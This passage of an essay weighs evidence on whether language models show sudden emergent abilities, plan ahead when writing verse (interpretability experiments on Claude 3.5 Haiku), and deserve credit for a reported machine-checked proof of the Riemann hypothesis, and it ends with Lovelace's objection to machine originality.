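Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many symbols were wrong, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of the 39 scoring rules, one for exact matches and one for multiple choice. They also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported this, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

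Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, they found that small models were getting better at predicting the right answer while their scores stayed flat. They thought this explanation was incomplete because it didn't show why the scores rose when they did.

Harsh scoring rules may create false jumps, and Schaeffer and colleagues had made some jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score, which for a multiple-choice question adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to each option. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes a stronger reply, that this score can improve without any gain in ability. On a four-option test where the right answers are evenly spread, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5 on average, and a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better,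 so the second score is twice as good, yet neither model uses the question. A smooth curve may therefore hide a real jump in ability.

The same paper found that abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a certain point, and that smoother scoring doesn't always remove the upturn in performance. Others doubt that the abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to a mix of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in a prompt.

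The most informative recent evidence comes from training the same model several times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses models of five sizes, with ten versions of each that differ only in their random starting values. Earlier work had found that, on many tasks, some versions of a model succeed reliably while others of the same size fail completely, and that more versions succeed at larger sizes. The new experiments show that the ability appears abruptly during training, when a model learns which earlier words to attend to for that task.

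This helps explain how both sides could be partly right. If two versions in ten succeed at one size, five at the next and eight at the next, the average rises smoothly even though each model either succeeds or fails. A company that trains only one large model sees a jump, and its timing is partly luck. But the models tested were very small, with at most 410 million adjustable numbers, so the pattern may differ in models a thousand times larger.

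In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested. All-or-nothing scoring clearly explains many of the early examples, but the claim that it explains all of them now looks too strong.

Whether the makers could have predicted an ability matters less for judging a machine than it seems to, because the model has the ability either way. If a better scoring rule had let OpenAI forecast GPT-3's 80% at addition, GPT-3 would have added just as well. A real jump isn't evidence of understanding either, since a model could suddenly acquire a shortcut. Someone who wants to know whether a model understands addition should test it on sums that don't appear in its training data and examine how it works out the answers internally.

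### A model that planned its rhymes

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to study how it writes rhyming couplets, and the result went against their expectation. They had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. A language model produces text one word or piece of a word at a time, so they guessed that it wrote the second line without much forethought and looked for a rhyme when it reached the end.

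The first line of one couplet was about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers found that the model had activated an internal representation of "rabbit" before it began the second line, and had then written a line that led up to the word.

They tested this by altering the model's internal representations before it began the line. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", which also rhymes. When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. If the model had chosen the last word only when it got there, these changes should not have reshaped the line in this way.

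That experiment is the evidence for planning, and it would be just as good if the researchers had expected the result. Their surprise adds a little, because people who hope to find something are more likely to see it in unclear data, and these researchers had been looking for the opposite. A reader who knew only that they were surprised would learn almost nothing about the model.

Under the Lovelace Test, the makers' new ability to explain the couplet would count against the model, but the explanation strengthened the case that the model had the right inner workings. It supports only a modest claim, that the model chose a rhyme before writing the line, as a competent writer of verse does. Carrots and rabbits are a familiar pair, and the experiment doesn't show that the couplet was original.

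### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's proof is a much stronger case for originality, because nobody had a proof for Claude to copy. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups used several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

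Lean checks that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but people have to confirm that the statement is the right one. The groups certified both, which rules out a bug, and an invalid argument can't pass by luck. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that another team soon reduced the proof to about 76,000 lines.

Copying from a finished proof is also very unlikely. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had been working on his own proof without AI for almost 12 years, and released an incomplete draft on the same day. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, which reprints a news report, quotes his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, as saying that Masullo's approach is completely different.

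The remaining question is how to divide the credit. Alpöge built on a proof that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method uses differentiation to find multiplicity, the number of times a function hits zero at the same point. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so a long chain of transformations called theta lifts replaced differentiation.

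In the announcement that Mowshowitz reprints, Alpöge takes credit for the plan to combine two ideas from a simplified problem and for finding the right setting in which to apply them. He credits Claude with tens of later steps that left him "in awe". His example is the length of the chain of transformations Claude suggested, which was √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand for a sum up to a million.

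It is less clear who thought of using a chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the idea, but he wrote that the earlier ideas "led us" to it. His timeline also begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so a rival company's model may deserve a share of the credit.

Nearly all of this rests on Alpöge's word. He works for the company that sells Claude, and he released the proof the day after its shares began trading, so he had a reason to praise the model. But he had also dreamed since college of solving this problem, which gave him a reason to claim the best steps for himself, and he credited many of them to Claude. He admits that he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them might make no sense. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved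 by AI* notes that he hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing he used.

Those records would be better evidence than any number of astonished comments. If they show that Alpöge suggested each main idea and Claude filled in routine detail, he deserves most of the credit. If he gave it a general direction and it came back with ideas he didn't recognise, Claude deserves much of the credit. Anthropic could also give Claude only the statement of the problem, without Alpöge's hints or the later literature, and see how far it gets. Steven Strogatz, another mathematician, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The comparison fits Claude's speed but perhaps understates its contribution, since a jockey knows the course and Alpöge could not have said beforehand where the proof would go.

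The proof is good evidence that Claude understands mathematics in the behavioural sense, because Claude behaved aptly on a problem that no one had solved. But when Alpöge asked it to write the argument out for people, it produced more than 250,000 pages that he called "slop". A candidate would have to explain the argument better than that to pass Turing's oral examination. The proof is very little evidence about Claude's inner workings, because nobody has reported an experiment on them like the one with the rhymes.

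Tao said that mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from the result, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. His complaint is about what people have gained so far and doesn't count against Claude's originality. A proof can be new and correct before anyone has fully understood it, and many theorems that assumed the hypothesis now hold without that assumption.

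### What is left of Lovelace's objection

Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. If that means someone must know the steps, the claim is false for Claude. Neither Alpöge nor the engineers who trained the model knew the steps of this proof, and Alpöge still can't explain all of it.

If it means that people must supply a goal and a starting point, it was true here. Riemann posed the question, Stepanov and others supplied methods, and Alpöge decided what to try. But the same is true of a doctoral student whose supervisor suggests a problem and a promising approach. We credit the supervisor for the suggestion and the student for the findings.

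So the objection is still a reason to check, case by case, what the people behind a machine contributed, but it no longer justifies a general rule that everything the machine produces is theirs. In October 2025, such a check showed that GPT-5 deserved credit only for a literature search. For the Riemann hypothesis, Claude deserves some of the credit for the proof, but nobody outside Anthropic can yet determine how much.
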